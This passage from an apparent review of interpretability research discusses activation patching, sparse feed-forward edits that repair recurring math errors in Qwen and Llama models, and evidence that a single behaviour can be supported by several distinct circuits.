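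Patching in both directions can also reveal a joint effect when the investigator doesn't know which components are involved, because the two directions give different results for components that must work together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an AND gate. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the difference equals the interaction between the patched component and everything that bypasses it. In the second row, restoring the query changes the gap by 0 and corrupting it in the successful run changes the gap by 6, so the interaction is 6. This indicates that something else is involved but doesn't identify it.

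A component's effect, measured alone, sometimes stays nearly the same when another component changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, used a four-run test on the names task in GPT-2 Small. They held a name mover's output fixed, changed an earlier head, and measured how much the name mover's effect on the answer changed. In the median run, it changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. Measuring the name mover alone would have given nearly the right effect in that case, but an investigator has to run the test to know that.

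Failed single patches are not enough to show that an error is spread out. An investigator can also rank components on other prompts, patch the top 5, 10, 20 and so on, and plot the answer gap. If the gap rises gradually and the ranked sets do little better than random ones, the error is probably spread out. If a small ranked set does much better, the error has a location that single patches missed. Testing every set is impossible, so even this evidence depends on how good the ranking is.

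### Sparse sets of components that repair recurring errors

*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some reasoning errors are less spread out than they seem. The study examined five recurring mistakes in each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, such as miscalculating change after fees. For each mistake, another model wrote 100 variants of a problem with the same mathematical structure.

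They then looked for rows of the feed-forward layers' matrices whose removal would correct the mistake. Each row, which produces one number in a layer's computation, had a switch, and the rest of the model stayed fixed. The search had three stages:

1. They trained the switches to make corrected solutions more likely while preserving answers the model already got right.
2. They let the model write its own solutions with some rows off, and adjusted the switches according to how good the solutions were.
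3. They turned rows back on wherever this did not reduce accuracy by more than a set tolerance.

Removing the selected rows, 0.26–0.44% of the total, raised Qwen's accuracy on the five sets from 0–4% to 76–94%. In Llama, removing 0.60–0.74% of the rows raised accuracy from 1–36% to 92–95%. These scores include the problems used in the search, which made up 80% of each set.

For two mistakes in each model, the researchers also applied the same training to ten random sets with the same density. The random sets averaged between 0% and 13.5% accuracy, and the best reached 30%, compared with 90 to 95% for the selected rows. This is a much stricter control than removing random components without training. Trained edits had worked at many random heads in Wang and Veitch's study of truthfulness, so RESCUE gives better evidence that the choice of components matters.

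However, the small fraction of rows that these errors depend on is spread across the model. Llama-3.1-8B has about a million of these rows, so 0.60 to 0.74% is roughly 6,000 to 8,000 of them. About two thirds were in the second half of the model, while in Qwen they were spread almost evenly between the two halves.

The selected rows also depend on how the problems are worded. When the researchers rephrased the problems without changing the mathematics, removing the original rows raised accuracy by 18 to 66 percentage points in Llama but only 8 to 23 in Qwen. On one set of problems about tracking changing quantities, removing those rows raised Qwen's accuracy from 1% to 91% with the original wording but only from 17% to 25% with the new wording. A new search on the rephrased problems found rows whose removal raised accuracy to 95%.

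Different rows may produce the same mistake when a problem is worded differently, or each search may find one of many sets of rows whose removal happens to help. Measuring how much the old and new sets overlap, and removing each set on the problems used to find the other, would help distinguish these explanations.

Liu and colleagues left all attention layers unchanged, so their experiment does not show whether a lookup contributed to the mistakes. A misdirected head could supply the wrong number, and removing rows in later layers could compensate for it.

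### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even when one set of components passes every test, other sets may pass too. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for a behaviour, and several recent papers examine whether a behaviour has only one.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to test exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They argue that choosing the simplest circuit would not settle which explanation is correct, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations,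 so a language model might have fewer than these toy networks suggest.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits, with a penalty for reusing connections the search had already found. On the names task, the search found two circuits that each scored 100% with everything else set to zero. They shared 96 of 2,351 connections, or 4.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that many different mechanisms support the same task during normal operation.

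However, when the researchers removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance, even though about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. The second circuit evidently did not maintain performance in that setting. The researchers also found a circuit of just three connections that scored 86.7% by itself. Its only attention head is the copy suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied, which lowers the right name's score in the intact model. A circuit that can perform a task alone therefore does not necessarily show how the full model performs it.

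The three connections have a joint effect. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different circuits can be samples of the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. On this view, two investigators could name different components without disagreeing about the mechanism.

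The most relevant evidence for diagnosing errors comes from an experiment that turned right answers into wrong ones. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions. In one, the model must identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it can answer "Scar". When Yavuz copied the values of 12 selected neurons from the first-step question, the model often favoured "Simba" instead, but copying 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

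In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the preference, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could reverse it alone. As with the even-numbered heads in Sandoval's study, blaming one subset and not the other would be arbitrary. These alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer gap was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, and neurons outside the group of 12 could provide further alternatives. If the same pattern holds for repairs, a wrong answer with a small gap will often have several equally good candidate locations, while a confident wrong answer is more likely to have just one.
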